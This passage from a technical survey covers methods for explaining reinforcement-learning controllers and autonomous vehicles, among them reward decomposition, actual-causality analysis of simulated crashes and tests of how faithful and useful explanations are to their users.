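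XRL-DINE also needs a controller that chooses by action values, but many modern controllers learn a policy directly. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues extended the decomposition to a broad class of these controllers in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022). Their method applies to actor-critic learners, which train one component to choose actions and another to estimate values. The second component can learn a separate estimate for each part of the reward.

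### One different action, then the same policy

An action value measures the expected result of taking one action and then following the current policy. Suppose the robot turns right, but its policy then makes it turn round at the next location and take the left corridor. The value of "right" is then the value of "left" minus the penalty for a short detour. The bars would show "right" as slightly worse on progress and energy, and the operator would learn nothing about the right-hand corridor.

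Someone who asks "why not right?" is usually asking about the whole route, so comparing complete plans answers the question better if a planner is available. For a learned controller, an engineer can hold the alternative action for longer in a simulator, as TalkToAgent does with pump voltages. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023) combines the reward parts with a display of where the alternative action would have led, so a user could see the robot turning round.

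For the same reason, multiplying the bars by new weights only roughly predicts what a system with other priorities would do. Doubling the weight on energy raises the loss from 2 to 4 and changes the choice to right. But a robot trained with the doubled weight might also drive more slowly afterwards, which would change the values of both actions.

Delays also make the bars harder to interpret. In the web application, a new server takes time to start, while turning down the dimmer speeds up responses immediately. A developer who compares the bars with what happens in the next few steps may wrongly conclude that the value shown for adding a server is incorrect.

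### Rules that no advantage can outweigh

Some rules cannot be traded off against other objectives. If the robot must never enter an operating theatre, no saving of time justifies doing so. A sum does not capture this, because it implies that enough of one objective can make up for any loss on another. Designers often put such rules into the reward as large penalties, which distorts the explanation. Feit and colleagues added a fixed penalty to all three parts of the reward whenever the controller tried an illegal action. A developer comparing an illegal action with a legal one would therefore see lower satisfaction, lower revenue and higher costs, even if the action would have affected none of them.

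The remedy is to remove forbidden actions before comparing the rest, and to give the rule as the reason they are missing. This is straightforward in the method of Sukkerd and colleagues, because its planning problem already includes a limit on one objective and can take others. An engineer can also solve the problem with and without the rule to see what difference it makes, for example four extra minutes per delivery. The people responsible for the rule can then decide whether to accept that difference.

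### Wrong estimates

The values may also be wrong. Juozapaitis and colleagues found an example with an earlier learning method, which calculates each part's value as if every later action will be the best one for that part alone. In a small grid game, the program stood directly below a treasure chest. It should have moved up, but it kept moving sideways into a wall until the game ended. The estimate for gold was based on fetching some gold later, and the estimate for treasure was based on still going for the chest. Staying put therefore appeared to yield both, while taking the treasure would have ended the game. The separate estimates revealed this inconsistency, which a single total would have hidden.

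The paper's own learning method estimates every part by assuming that later actions will be the best ones for the total. It provably converges to the correct values if the program stores a separate entry for each state and action. The proof does not cover neural networks, but a simple network's errors fell almost to zero in the grid game.

Values can also be wrong because of how a controller explores. The program in the experiment by Anderson and colleagues learned its values while taking some actions at random. As a result, its values predicted heavy penalties for hitting friendly units even when it attacked enemies, although the trained program apparently never attacked a friend if it had another option. Only eight of the 124 participants noticed the error. All eight had seen the reward bars, so the bars helped, but most people who saw them still missed it.

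An explanation based on wrong values can be correct about why the controller acted even if the action was bad, as with a planner that has the wrong collision probabilities. To check the action itself, an engineer can restart a simulator many times from the recorded state, try each action, let the policy continue, and compare the average rewards for each part with the estimates. This check matters most for close decisions, such as the one at the junction, where the estimated total for turning left is only 1 higher than for turning right. That difference is calculated from six estimates, three for each action. If each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.5, the error in the difference has a standard deviation of about 1.2, and there is roughly a one-in-five chance that turning right would have been better.

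## Finding the joint causes of a failure

Engineers can also use a simulator to find out why a system failed. The simplest way is to remove one thing from the recorded situation, rerun it in the simulator and see whether the failure still happens. Lawyers and philosophers call this the but-for test, which counts a factor as a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. The test gives the wrong answer when any one of several factors would have been enough to produce the outcome. For example, if two arsonists each drop a match in a dry forest, and either match is enough to burn it down, removing just one match would not prevent the fire, so neither arsonist counts as a cause under the test.

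The same problem occurs in Yaacov and colleagues' simulation, where a neural network steers a car around obstacles on a track. In one example, the car crashes into obstacle 6. Removing only obstacle 1 or only obstacle 3 does not prevent the crash, but removing both does. An engineer who removed one obstacle at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

Researchers still often remove objects one at a time. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026), in *Attention Is Not Relevance*, tested whether a driving network's attention weights identify the objects that influence its driving. These weights control how much information the network takes from each object around the car. The researchers removed each object in turn from more than 80,000 simulated scenes and counted it as relevant if its removal changed the planned speed by more than 2 metres per second or the planned path by more than 1.5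 metres on average. Attention was a poor guide to relevance, especially on multi-lane roads and at intersections. However, if two pedestrians cross side by side and either alone would make the car brake, this procedure labels both as irrelevant. Some objects that attention seemed to flag by mistake may therefore matter jointly.

### Actual causality

Actual causality is a theory of what caused one particular event, as opposed to what tends to cause events of that kind. In the version by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl that Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, build on, a factor is a cause of an outcome under three conditions:

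1. The factor and the outcome both occurred.
2. One can set other variables so that the outcome would change if the factor changed, but would stay the same as long as the factor kept its actual value.
3. The cause contains nothing superfluous.

If one arsonist had stayed at home, the fire would have depended on the other's match. Each arsonist is therefore an actual cause.

Chockler and Halpern extend this to a degree of responsibility, 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the factor. In an election won by 6 votes to 5, every vote for the winner has a responsibility of 1. If the result is 11 to 0, five voters have to switch sides before any remaining vote becomes decisive, so each vote has a responsibility of 1/6. Any six of the eleven votes would have been enough to win, so 462 different sets of six votes explain the victory equally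 well.

Responsibility in this sense differs from blame, which in their account also depends on what the person knew or should have known, and from moral responsibility, which involves intentions and the available alternatives. A high score for a parked van therefore does not mean that its driver did anything wrong.

Philosophers and computer scientists have not agreed on one definition of a cause. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) proposes a stricter definition, under which what we ordinarily call a cause is often only part of one. According to the paper, we can show that a definition is useful but cannot convincingly prove it right.

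### Reproducing a crash and preventing it

To apply the theory to the car, Yaacov and colleagues give each obstacle a switch that says whether it is present or removed. The shape of the track stays fixed. One further variable records whether a run ends in the same failure as the original. They then define two kinds of explanation:

- A sufficient explanation is a minimal set of obstacles that reproduces the failure on an otherwise empty track.
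- A necessary explanation is a minimal set of obstacles whose removal from the original scene prevents the failure.

A set is minimal if no smaller part of it would do. An obstacle's degree of responsibility is one divided by the size of the smallest necessary explanation that contains it, or zero if there is none. In the example, the results are:

| Obstacles on the track | Same crash? |
|---|---|
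| All | Yes |
| Only 3, 5 and 6 | Yes |
| Only 1, 5 and 6 | Yes |
| Only 1 and 3 | No |
| All except 3 | Yes |
| All except 1 and 3 | No |

Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are a sufficient explanation, and so are 1, 5 and 6. Removing only obstacle 3 therefore doesn't prevent the collision, because obstacles 1, 5 and 6 are still enough to cause it. Obstacles 1 and 3 together are a necessary explanation, so each has a responsibility of ½. Obstacle 6 has a responsibility of 1, because the car cannot hit an obstacle that isn't there. This answer is trivial, so the researchers never removed the obstacle that the car hit during their experiments.

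An engineer who wants to reproduce the crash needs a sufficient explanation. Keeping obstacles 3, 5 and 6 and varying the rest can produce more scenes with the same crash, which is useful when failures are rare. Preventing the crash requires a necessary explanation, because someone who knew only that 3, 5 and 6 were sufficient might move obstacle 3 and still see the car crash. Obstacles 1 and 3, the set useful for repair, don't help with debugging because a track with only those two does not reproduce the crash.

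The engineer has to test removals directly, rather than infer their effects from the sufficient explanations. A car steers around obstacles, so adding one may push it onto a safer path, and removing one may lead it onto a more dangerous path. If adding obstacles could never prevent a crash, a removal would prevent the crash exactly when it took at least one obstacle from every sufficient explanation. Removing obstacle 5 would then be enough, provided that the two sufficient explanations above were the only ones.

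The switches also leave out the order of events. Chockler and Halpern discuss two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it otherwise. In a model that contains only the two throws, both children are causes. To give Billy a responsibility of zero, the model also needs variables for whose rock hit the bottle. Similarly, obstacle 3 may have diverted the car, while obstacle 1 would have done so only if obstacle 3 had been absent. With the switches alone, both would still have a responsibility of ½. A repair has to deal with both obstacles in any case, but an accident investigator should also examine the recorded path and sensor data to establish which one diverted the car.

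### What counts as the same failure

The explanation also depends on how the engineer classifies failures. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) shows a run in which the car still crashes after an obstacle is removed, but in a different place. If the engineer records only whether the car crashed, the search may explain a different accident. But if two runs count as the same failure only when the car follows exactly the same path, removing almost any obstacle changes the outcome, and there may be no useful explanation. The researchers used an intermediate criterion, classifying crashes by the obstacle that the car hit.

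As a result, removing a necessary explanation guarantees only that the car no longer fails in the same way. It may hit something else instead, so an engineer should check that the car reaches the end of the track.

Elimelech and colleagues also restrict explanations to obstacles that the car's sensors detected. Otherwise, the explanation of an early crash might include undetected obstacles near the end of the track. Because the track stays fixed, the method cannot identify a sharp bend as a cause, even if the obstacles would be harmless on a straight road. The explanation should therefore mention the track.

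The definitions also assume that the same scene always produces the same run. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez found that listing the same objects in a different order could change their network's plan, and set their thresholds high enough to exclude 99% of such changes. If a simulator or controller behaves randomly, an engineer needs several runs for each set of obstacles and has to decide how large a drop in the crash rate counts as prevention.

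### Searching for a necessary explanation

If a scene has 15 obstacles and the one that the car hit stays in place, there are 16,384 sets of obstacles to remove. Yaacov and colleagues use estimates of responsibility to shorten the search:

1. Run the original scene and list the obstacles that the car observed and that someone could move.
2. Remove random sets of these obstacles, and rerun the simulation for each set. The researchers used 50 sets.
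3. Keep the sets whose removal changed the outcome, except those that contain a smaller such set.
4. Estimate each obstacle's responsibility as one divided by the size of the smallest remaining set that contains it.
5. Starting with the highest estimate, remove more and more obstacles until the outcome changes.
6. Test the subsets of the removed obstacles and return the smallest one that works.

Poor estimates can lengthen the search, but they don't invalidate the answer, because the simulator tests every candidate. Step 6 has at most eight subsets to test if step 5 removes three obstacles, but up to 1,024 if it removes ten. The result is minimal, although a smaller necessary explanation may exist among other obstacles. The method also assumes that removing all the movable obstacles prevents the crash.

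The researchers tested the search in two driving simulators, LiteRacer and MetaDrive. LiteRacer had 12 track settings, which combined three shapes with two lengths and two widths, and MetaDrive had three. For each setting they generated 100 crashes, 20 for each number of obstacles from 15 to 19. They compared their method with an exhaustive search that tries single obstacles, then pairs, then larger sets. The guided search needed fewer simulation runs in all 75 combinations of setting and number of obstacles, but the savings varied widely:

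| Setting | Obstacles | Runs, exhaustive | Runs, guided | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiteRacer, short wide lane-shift track | 18 | 300 | 66 | 78% |
| LiteRacer, short narrow sine-shaped track | 15 | 442 | 161 | 64% |
| LiteRacer, short narrow segmented track | 19 | 3,169 | 2,305 | 27% |
| MetaDrive, curved track | 19 | 340 | 324 | 5% |

The ranking always requires 50 initial runs, and in some MetaDrive settings it saved only slightly more runs than that. The exhaustive results also show how often failures have joint causes. With 14 removable obstacles, testing each obstacle alone and every pair takes only 105 runs. The exhaustive search took 442, so in some of these crashes the engineer had to remove at least three obstacles to change the outcome.

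The guided search can need more runs than exhaustive search if its initial sample is too small. Elimelech and colleagues had used a similar method to find sufficient explanations for 32 crashes. For the eight crashes with 15 obstacles, exhaustive search took a median of 1,152 runs. The guided search took 399 with an initial sample of 200, but 1,261 with a sample of 100. The smallest sufficient explanations in this group had a median of three obstacles, so most of the obstacles were typically not needed to reproduce the crash.

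### Finding a similar scene without the failure

A necessary explanation identifies which obstacles to change, but avoiding the failure may not require removing them completely. An engineer may prefer a counterfactual that moves them as little as possible. Yaacov and colleagues use a third of their simulation runs to find necessary explanations. They use the rest to shift the obstacles in one of these explanations at random, and return the scene closest to the original among those that avoid the failure.

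They compared this with random changes to the whole scene and with DeCaF, a method designed for inputs that vary over time (Ghazal, Yusuf and Gaaloul, 2026, *Towards Counterfactual Explanation and Assertion Inference for CPS Debugging*). In one DeCaF example, a simulated car's engine exceeds its speed limit of 4,750 revolutions per minute. DeCaF prevents this by changing two of the seven throttle values and one of the three brake values. It then derives a rule that includes keeping the throttle at or below 54.5 for the first seven seconds. To find such changes, DeCaF learns from earlier tests which inputs pass and which fail. Its most successful version then searches for passing tests close to the failed one. On three simulated vehicle systems, this version repaired 82% of failures on average.

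With 400 runs per crash, the method based on necessary explanations and random search avoided the original failure in every LiteRacer case, while DeCaF missed some. In MetaDrive, no method always succeeded, but the method based on necessary explanations had the highest success rate in every setting. It also produced the scenes closest to the original in 74 of the 75 combinations of setting and number of obstacles. On the short narrow sine-shaped track with 15 obstacles, for example, its average distance from the original scene was 0.25, compared with 0.38 for DeCaF and 0.58 for random search. The exception was the long narrow lane-shift track with 15 obstacles, where its average distance was 0.49 and DeCaF's was 0.39.

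These averages include only the crashes for which all three methods succeeded, so they leave out the hardest cases. With smaller budgets on the 19-obstacle tracks, the new method and DeCaF found scenes at similar distances. A scene counted as a success if it avoided the original failure, so one in which the car hit a different obstacle could have counted.

Ghazal and colleagues also use "necessary" and "sufficient", but to describe repairs. A repair is necessary if undoing part of it brings the failure back, and sufficient if the system still passes when the other inputs vary at random. Both measures cover only the repairs a method finds, so a high score is weak evidence that the method finds repairs often. Random search scored highest but repaired only about half of the failures.

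### When other road users react

Yaacov and colleagues assume that each obstacle can disappear without affecting the others. This is reasonable for traffic cones but not for vehicles, which react to each other. Suppose a lorry brakes, a van behind it swerves into the next lane, and a self-driving car hits the van. If an engineer removes the lorry but replays the van's recorded path, the van still swerves and the crash still happens. If the simulated van can react, it stays in its lane and there is no crash, so the lorry counts as a cause only in this second simulation.

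*Generating Causal Explanations of Vehicular Agent Behavioural Interactions with Learnt Reward Profiles* (2025) compares two simulated worlds that differ in one vehicle's action, such as whether it overtakes. If another vehicle acts differently in the two worlds, the method infers a causal link. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) splits an action's effect into the part that passes through other agents' later actions and the part that passes through the state of the environment. In the example, the lorry's effect on the crash passes through the van driver's decision to swerve.

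Recordings cannot show how the van would have behaved without the lorry. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) points out that real driving provides only one outcome per episode, so its benchmark uses a simulator. When the car acts differently, the benchmark replays everything else unchanged. *ReactDrive* (2026) instead generates video in which other road users respond to the car. People preferred its reactions to those of five other systems in 96% of 623 comparisons, but they could judge only whether the reactions looked plausible, not whether these drivers would have reacted that way. An explanation of a crash in traffic should therefore state how the simulation modelled the other drivers.

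Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Who is Responsible?*, divide responsibility for a crash among the drivers. For each moment before the crash, the researchers suppose that some drivers take the safest available action while the others repeat what they actually did, and that everyone drives as safely as possible afterwards. They calculate the probability of a crash for each group of drivers and use the Shapley value to divide the difference in probability. The assumption about later driving isolates the effect of one moment, but real drivers may be less careful, so a small correction may look more effective than it would have been.

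The degree of responsibility based on the Shapley value also differs from the one that Yaacov and colleagues base on necessary explanations. Suppose two drivers crash, and either could have prevented it alone. Yaacov and colleagues' definition gives each driver a responsibility of 1, but the Shapley value gives each ½. If both had to act differently to prevent the crash, both methods give each driver ½. The Shapley value therefore doesn't show whether one driver could have prevented the crash alone.

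Even within actual causality, an agent's responsibility score can depend on which definition is used. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) reports simulations in which most runs had at least 13 actual causes. Correcting for properties that some definitions violated changed the agents' responsibility scores, with a maximum total change of between 50% and 112% depending on the method. Reports of such scores should therefore state the definition used.

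### Explaining traffic to passengers

Passengers more often ask about a surprising manoeuvre than about a crash. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents CEMA, a method for answering such questions. CEMA starts from a time before the manoeuvre and simulates 100 ways the traffic could have developed, with other vehicles pursuing different goals. It then identifies behaviour by other vehicles that tends to occur with the manoeuvre, and compares the expected rewards with and without the manoeuvre. In one scenario, the car changes lanes after another vehicle cuts in front and slows down to turn right. CEMA explains that changing lanes saves time because the other vehicle is slower. It found the same main causes when the researchers increased the number of vehicles to 20.

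A ranking based on such associations can hide joint causes. For example, one car might brake only if a van slows down and a cyclist is alongside, while another brakes if either happens. If each event occurs independently in half of the simulations, the correlation between the van slowing and the car braking is 0.58 for both cars. Yet removing the van would prevent the first car from braking, while the second would still brake for the cyclist. An engineer has to look at combinations of events to tell the cars apart.

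In the user study, 54 people wrote explanations of the car's behaviour, and 200 others rated a mixture of these and CEMA's. On average, CEMA's explanations scored at least as well as the best human ones. People who answered questions about trust after rating the explanations reported slightly more trust than those who answered beforehand (0.11 points, from an estimated average of 1.53). But only 5 of the 30 explanations for each scenario came from CEMA, and each participant rated ten, so on average they saw fewer than two of CEMA's per scenario. The difference in trust may therefore come from reading explanations in general. Trust also remained low, and several participants wanted the car to drive more cautiously, but explanations don't change how it drives.

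CEMA explains a car's actions by giving both the car's goal and the behaviour of other vehicles, which fits how people themselves explain driving. In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (2024), people who watched short videos of self-driving cars often explained the cars' behaviour in terms of goals and beliefs. A passenger may therefore find "to get there sooner, because the car ahead is slowing down" more natural than a list of objects that influenced the steering.

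AXIS, a successor to CEMA, is the method mentioned earlier in which a language model queries a simulator. In *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2025) tested it with five language models on ten driving scenarios with up to five vehicles. Access to the simulator raised the correctness scores of all five models, for example from 3.59 to 4.23 out of 5 for o4-mini. Predictions of the car's goal improved for four models, but predictions of its next action improved for two and worsened for three.

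Another language model gave these scores, and the researchers leave a study with people to future work. They also selected the best-scoring explanation from up to ten rounds of simulation, while the models without a simulator had only one attempt, so part of the improvement may come from the selection. Each request AXIS makes to remove a vehicle from the simulation can name only one. To find joint causes reliably, it would need a way to remove several at once.

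## Checking the explanation against the system and with its users

An explanation needs one test of whether it is true of the system and another of whether it helps the person who reads it, because a true explanation can still be unhelpful. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) describes a study in which people had to work out which action a decision tree would choose. The tree imitated a game-playing network. A perfect score would have shown that people could read the tree, but not that the tree described the network. The researchers had picked this tree partly because it played better than the network, so the two probably acted differently in some situations.

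### Predicting what the system will do

Someone who has only a true explanation should be able to work out what the system will do in new situations. An engineer can test this in five steps:

1. Set aside complete recorded runs before making the explanation. Successive records resemble each other, so single records from the same runs would make the test too easy.
2. For each state in these runs, write down the output that follows from the explanation, without looking at what the system did.
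3. Run the system on the same states and measure the agreement for each region and each output.
4. Change the variables that the explanation names and check whether the output moves as stated.
5. Repeat the test with new samples, and again whenever developers retrain the system.

The agreement in step 3 is the explanation's fidelity. When a system chooses from a list of actions, fidelity is usually the share of states in which the predicted and actual actions match. For continuous outputs such as a pump voltage, *ORCAID* (2026), which presents a method for summarising controllers as rules, uses the mean squared difference on test data. If the explanation yields no prediction for a state, the engineer should record a gap. Otherwise a vague explanation could score well because difficult cases were left out.

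High agreement between an explanation and the system may also mean little if the system nearly always does the same thing. *XRL-Bench* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024) presents a set of standard tests for explanations of learned controllers. In its recordings of the game Flappy Bird, the controller does nothing about ten times as often as it flaps, so the explanation "it never flaps" would agree with the controller in about 91% of states. *ReShap* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which one type of trained agent repeated a single action throughout the recorded play of two games. An engineer should compare the explanation's agreement with that of a guess that always names the most common action, and score the rare actions separately.

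*ORCAID* and *ReShap* measure both the reward an imitation gets and its fidelity to the original system. Both measures are needed because a copy of the delivery robot could get the same reward as the original by taking a different corridor of equal length. An operator who relied on the copy while standing in the original robot's corridor would have the wrong idea of where the robot was going.

Errors also accumulate when someone uses an explanation to predict a whole route. If it gives the right action in 95% of states and the errors are independent, the chance of predicting 20 steps in a row correctly is 36%. One wrong step may lead to states that the recorded runs don't contain. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, warn that a model trained to imitate a controller may fail in states that weren't in its examples.

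### Scoring each region and each output

Suppose an explanation predicts whether the delivery robot will stop or drive on. It is always right in ordinary corridors, which make up 90% of the robot's states, and right half of the time in crowded lift lobbies, which make up the other 10%. The overall agreement is

0.9 · 100% + 0.1 · 50% = 95%

In the lobbies, where a collision is most likely, the explanation is no better than a coin toss. More generally, if the overall agreement is A and a context fills a share s of the states, the agreement within that context can be as low as

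1 − (1 − A)/s

or zero if this is negative. With 95% overall, the agreement could be as low as 75% in a context that fills 20% of states, and zero in one that fills 5%.

In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) propose reporting the gap between average fidelity and fidelity in the worst-explained group, which is 45 percentage points in the example. They measured this gap between groups of people in data on income, law students, intensive-care patients and criminal defendants, using two types of black box and four explanation methods. Fidelity for disadvantaged groups was up to 21% lower than the average. Training the explanations with balanced groups, or giving more weight to badly explained groups, reduced the gaps in some settings but did not eliminate them.

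They also prove that, for any two contexts, the error in the difference an explanation implies between them equals the difference between its mean errors in each. If an explanation puts the robot's speed 0.1 too high in crowded corridors and 0.1 too low in clear ones, it understates the effect of crowding by 0.2. When both kinds of corridor are equally common, the errors average to zero, so the overall mean error would not reveal the mistake.

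Balagopalan and colleagues did not examine combinations of groups because they had too few records. An explanation of an autonomous system may be weakest for such combinations, because variables that interact have different effects together than separately. An engineer who doesn't know which conditions to check can fit a decision tree to the explanation's errors to find conditions under which it is often wrong. Some of these conditions will show high error only by chance, so the engineer should test each one on states not used in the search.

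A perfect score in a small region is weak evidence that an explanation is accurate. If the explanation is right in all of n independent states, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Thirty correct predictions are therefore compatible with an error rate of 10%, and 300 with 1%.

When a system sets several outputs, the engineer should score the explanation on each output and then on the combination. If an explanation predicts each of the two pump voltages correctly in 90% of states, it predicts both together in between 80% and 90%. Cubist and RuleFit, two of the methods that *ORCAID* uses for comparison, build a separate model for each output. Each model could be accurate on its own, but together they could still predict pairs of voltages that the controller never chooses.

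### Changing the variables that an explanation names

An explanation can predict a system's behavior well and still identify the wrong causes. If x₂ copies x₁, an explanation based on x₂ predicts the behavior as well as one based on x₁, even if the system never reads x₂. To find out which variable the system uses, someone has to change one without changing the other.

Researchers have often left out this step. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) reviewed explanations based on saliency maps and found 46 claims about game-playing programs in 11 papers. Only three of the claims had any further experimental support. One popular claim concerned Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. The maps highlighted a tunnel through the bricks, which suggested that the program had learned to aim at tunnels. Atrey and colleagues moved the tunnel sideways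 and redrew the maps. If the claim were true, the highlighting should have followed the tunnel, but it did not.

The researchers moved the bricks in the game instead of blurring pixels, so the program saw an image that the game could produce. They also recommend making each claim falsifiable by stating which feature matters, what the program has learned about it, and what behaviour should follow. It is hard to think of an experiment that could refute one claim they reviewed, that a program had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

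The way a tester changes the variables can decide the result. Xiong and colleagues compared seven attribution methods on four games with numerical inputs. One test sets variables to zero and checks whether the action stays the same. Another adds a little random noise and measures how far the network's output moves. TabularSHAP, their own method, came first in seven of eight comparisons with the first test and in one of eight with the second. In Cart Pole, where the controller balances a pole on a moving cart, the two tests gave opposite verdicts on its ranking of the variables:

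| Test of TabularSHAP in Cart Pole | Important variables changed | Unimportant variables changed |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the original action after setting variables to zero | 0.134 | 0.960 |
| Movement of the output after adding noise | 0.452 | 0.522 |

The ranking looks excellent in the first row, but in the second, the supposedly unimportant variables matter slightly more. Setting a variable to zero also does not remove it. In Cart Pole, setting the angle to zero gives the controller the same angle reading as an upright pole. Xiong and colleagues also calculated each score under two definitions of importance and kept the better one, which makes every method look better. A tester should use changes that the system could encounter in operation and report which changes were used.

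When inputs interact, the tester also has to make the change in the context the explanation describes. A tester who raised urgency in randomly chosen states would find that the delivery robot speeds up on average, and might wrongly reject the explanation that urgency slows it down in crowded corridors. If an explanation names two causes that were each sufficient, as with two of the obstacles in the car's crash, the tester has to remove both to see whether the outcome changes.

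A control is useful too. *D'BEAST* (2026) explains a driving agent's choice by a group of bad experiences from its training, which taught it to avoid the alternative. It tests each explanation in three ways:

- Without those experiences, does the agent choose the alternative that the explanation was about, or some third action?
- If the researchers remove the same number of other bad experiences at random, does the decision stay the same?
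- Does the changed decision alter how the car drives from then on?

The second question is needed because the system may be so unstable that almost any change would alter its decision. An engineer who tests variables can check for this by changing some that the explanation does not name.

Engineers can test an explanation by repairing the fault it points to and checking whether the system's behaviour changes as expected. Xiong and colleagues describe computer-controlled fighters in the game *Naraka: Bladepoint* that struck twice before using a special skill, when an expert would strike once. TabularSHAP attributed the delay mainly to an input that marked the skill as unavailable. This score came from a set of decision trees that imitated the fighter's network, so it only suggested where to look. The engineers investigated and found that, because of a programming error, the software failed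 to register that the fighter was still on the ground after an attack. After they corrected the error, the fighters learned the expert's sequence.

### Repeating the test

An explanation that changes completely when the situation changes slightly is suspicious. *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (2022) argues that when similar situations receive different explanations, it is not credible that all of them are correct. Xiong and colleagues measure this instability as the largest relative change in an explanation, divided by the relative change in the input. TabularSHAP scored about 1 in a basketball game and about 31 in Cart Pole, so a good score on one system is little evidence that a method will be stable on another.

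Stability needs careful interpretation when a controller acts by thresholds, because a correct explanation has to change where the behaviour does. Countermeasures stop helping the drone fleet at altitude level 4, so an explanation that stayed the same there would be stable but wrong. The engineer should therefore compare situations within one region and, where the explanation jumps, check whether the system's behaviour jumps too.

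Retraining can make a correct explanation false. *STACHE* (2025) maps the states around a given one in which an agent would take the same action. Early in one agent's training, this region contained nine states, some of them apparently unrelated, and the agent tried to move north, an invalid move. Later it correctly chose to pick something up, and the region had shrunk to three states. An explanation from the early stage would have been wrong about both the later agent's action and the region's boundary. Engineers should keep the test states and predictions so that they can rerun the comparison on every new version with little effort.

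### Whether explanations help people

In the second test, a person gets the explanation and a task that it should make easier. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which only 16 of 74 papers on explaining learned controllers included a study with users.

Their own study tested whether people can tell what a controller is trying to achieve. They trained four agents to play Ms. Pacman, one rewarded for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, one for surviving, and one for losing a life quickly. Each of 100 participants saw game situations with an explanation of one agent's decision and chose that agent's goal from the four. Each participant answered four questions for each of four types of explanation. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

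| Explanation | Correct goals | Self-rated understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Expected rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Sentence describing the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Map of the influential parts of the screen | 22.5% | 3.23 |

Participants felt they understood the sentence almost as well as the video, but their answers with the sentence were little better than guesses. The forecast of rewards ranked second in accuracy but last in the ratings. Participants' confidence in individual answers was no better a guide to accuracy. With the sentences, participants who were "very confident" were right 21% of the time. With the maps, participants were confident or very confident in nearly half of their answers, and about 24% of those answers were correct.

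People using the maps did worse than guessing because the maps misled them consistently. For each of the four goals, the most popular answer was wrong. Towers and colleagues suggest that participants expected a network to look at the same things as a person with that goal.

Accuracy with the reward forecasts also varied by context, which the overall average doesn't show. Participants recognised the agent whose goal was to lose a life in 50.5% of cases, because it was the only one that predicted negative rewards. Their average accuracy for the other three goals was about 30%.

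The task favors explanations of future behavior, so the ranking may not hold for other questions. Someone who wants to know which sensor reading triggered an action, for example, would learn little from a video. The study also had no group that saw the situations without explanations, no attention checks after the start, and only four questions per person for each type. The study is still good evidence that feeling informed is different from being able to predict. Balagopalan and colleagues cite similar research in which explanations of a bad model made people more likely to trust it even when it was clearly wrong.

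In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Winikoff (2026) studied trust instead of prediction. A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent chooses its actions based on explicit beliefs, goals and preferences, so software can list the ones behind each action. In one example, an agent fetches its own staff card to get coffee from a kitchen. The full explanation has six parts, including that a colleague with a coffee machine is not in her office and that the agent prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee. If someone asks why it took its own card instead of a colleague's, only two parts remain: its own card was available, and it prefers to use that one.

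Participants read about a robot that makes pancakes and a search-and-rescue drone, with three scenarios each. One group received full explanations, another contrastive ones and a third none. Winikoff received 161 responses and analysed 104, after excluding people who failed attention checks or gave inconsistent answers about trust. The median trust on a scale from 1 to 5 was:

| Explanation | Pancake robot | Rescue drone |
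|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 3.5 | 3.67 |
| None | 3.33 | 3.5 |
| Full | 3.0 | 3.17 |

One passage of the paper reverses the two figures for full explanations. Contrastive explanations led to significantly more trust than full ones, but neither type differed significantly from no explanation. In two of the six scenarios, people who read a full explanation were less sure that the system had acted correctly than people who read none.

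Contrastive explanations also raised participants' own ratings of their understanding in one scenario out of six. With six tests at the 5% level, there is about a one-in-four chance of at least one such result even if the explanations make no difference. Participants preferred the contrastive version in two scenarios and the full version in two, and had no clear preference in the other two. In one scenario, the contrastive explanation compared flipping a pancake with a spatula to tossing it in the air, but didn't mention that the pancake was ready to flip, which was probably what people wanted to know.

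Nobody in this study had to predict what the robot or drone would do. Both systems behaved sensibly, so more trust was a good result. A good explanation of a faulty system should lower trust, and a study has to include faulty systems to test whether it does. The route study by Sukkerd and colleagues included such cases.

A useful test with users needs a comparison group that sees no explanations, tasks with correct answers, cases in which the system is wrong, and a question about participants' confidence. The tasks should come from all the regions, because people may predict the system well in ordinary corridors but badly in crowded lobbies.

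### How much people can follow, and when to interrupt them

A reader must keep several conditions in mind to apply a context-dependent explanation. Three yes-or-no conditions give eight contexts, and five give 32. Neither Towers and colleagues nor Winikoff varied the number of interacting conditions, so their results do not show how many people can keep track of. The other evidence is indirect. In the test of CALM's regional curves, participants still got 46% of the questions wrong. Each question in *ReShap*'s user study gave the values of three variables and asked people to follow one decision tree, so the study tested only one level of difficulty. Milani and colleagues note that cognitive load, the mental effort a task requires, is hard to measure but essential to assess.

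Engineers can find out how many conditions their own users can handle by writing explanations with one, two, three and four conditions and asking people to use them to predict what the system will do in new situations. They can stop adding conditions when the predictions no longer improve. More conditions make an explanation more faithful but harder to apply, so the best version for an operator may be less faithful than the best one for a developer. In that case, the operator should know when the shorter version fails.

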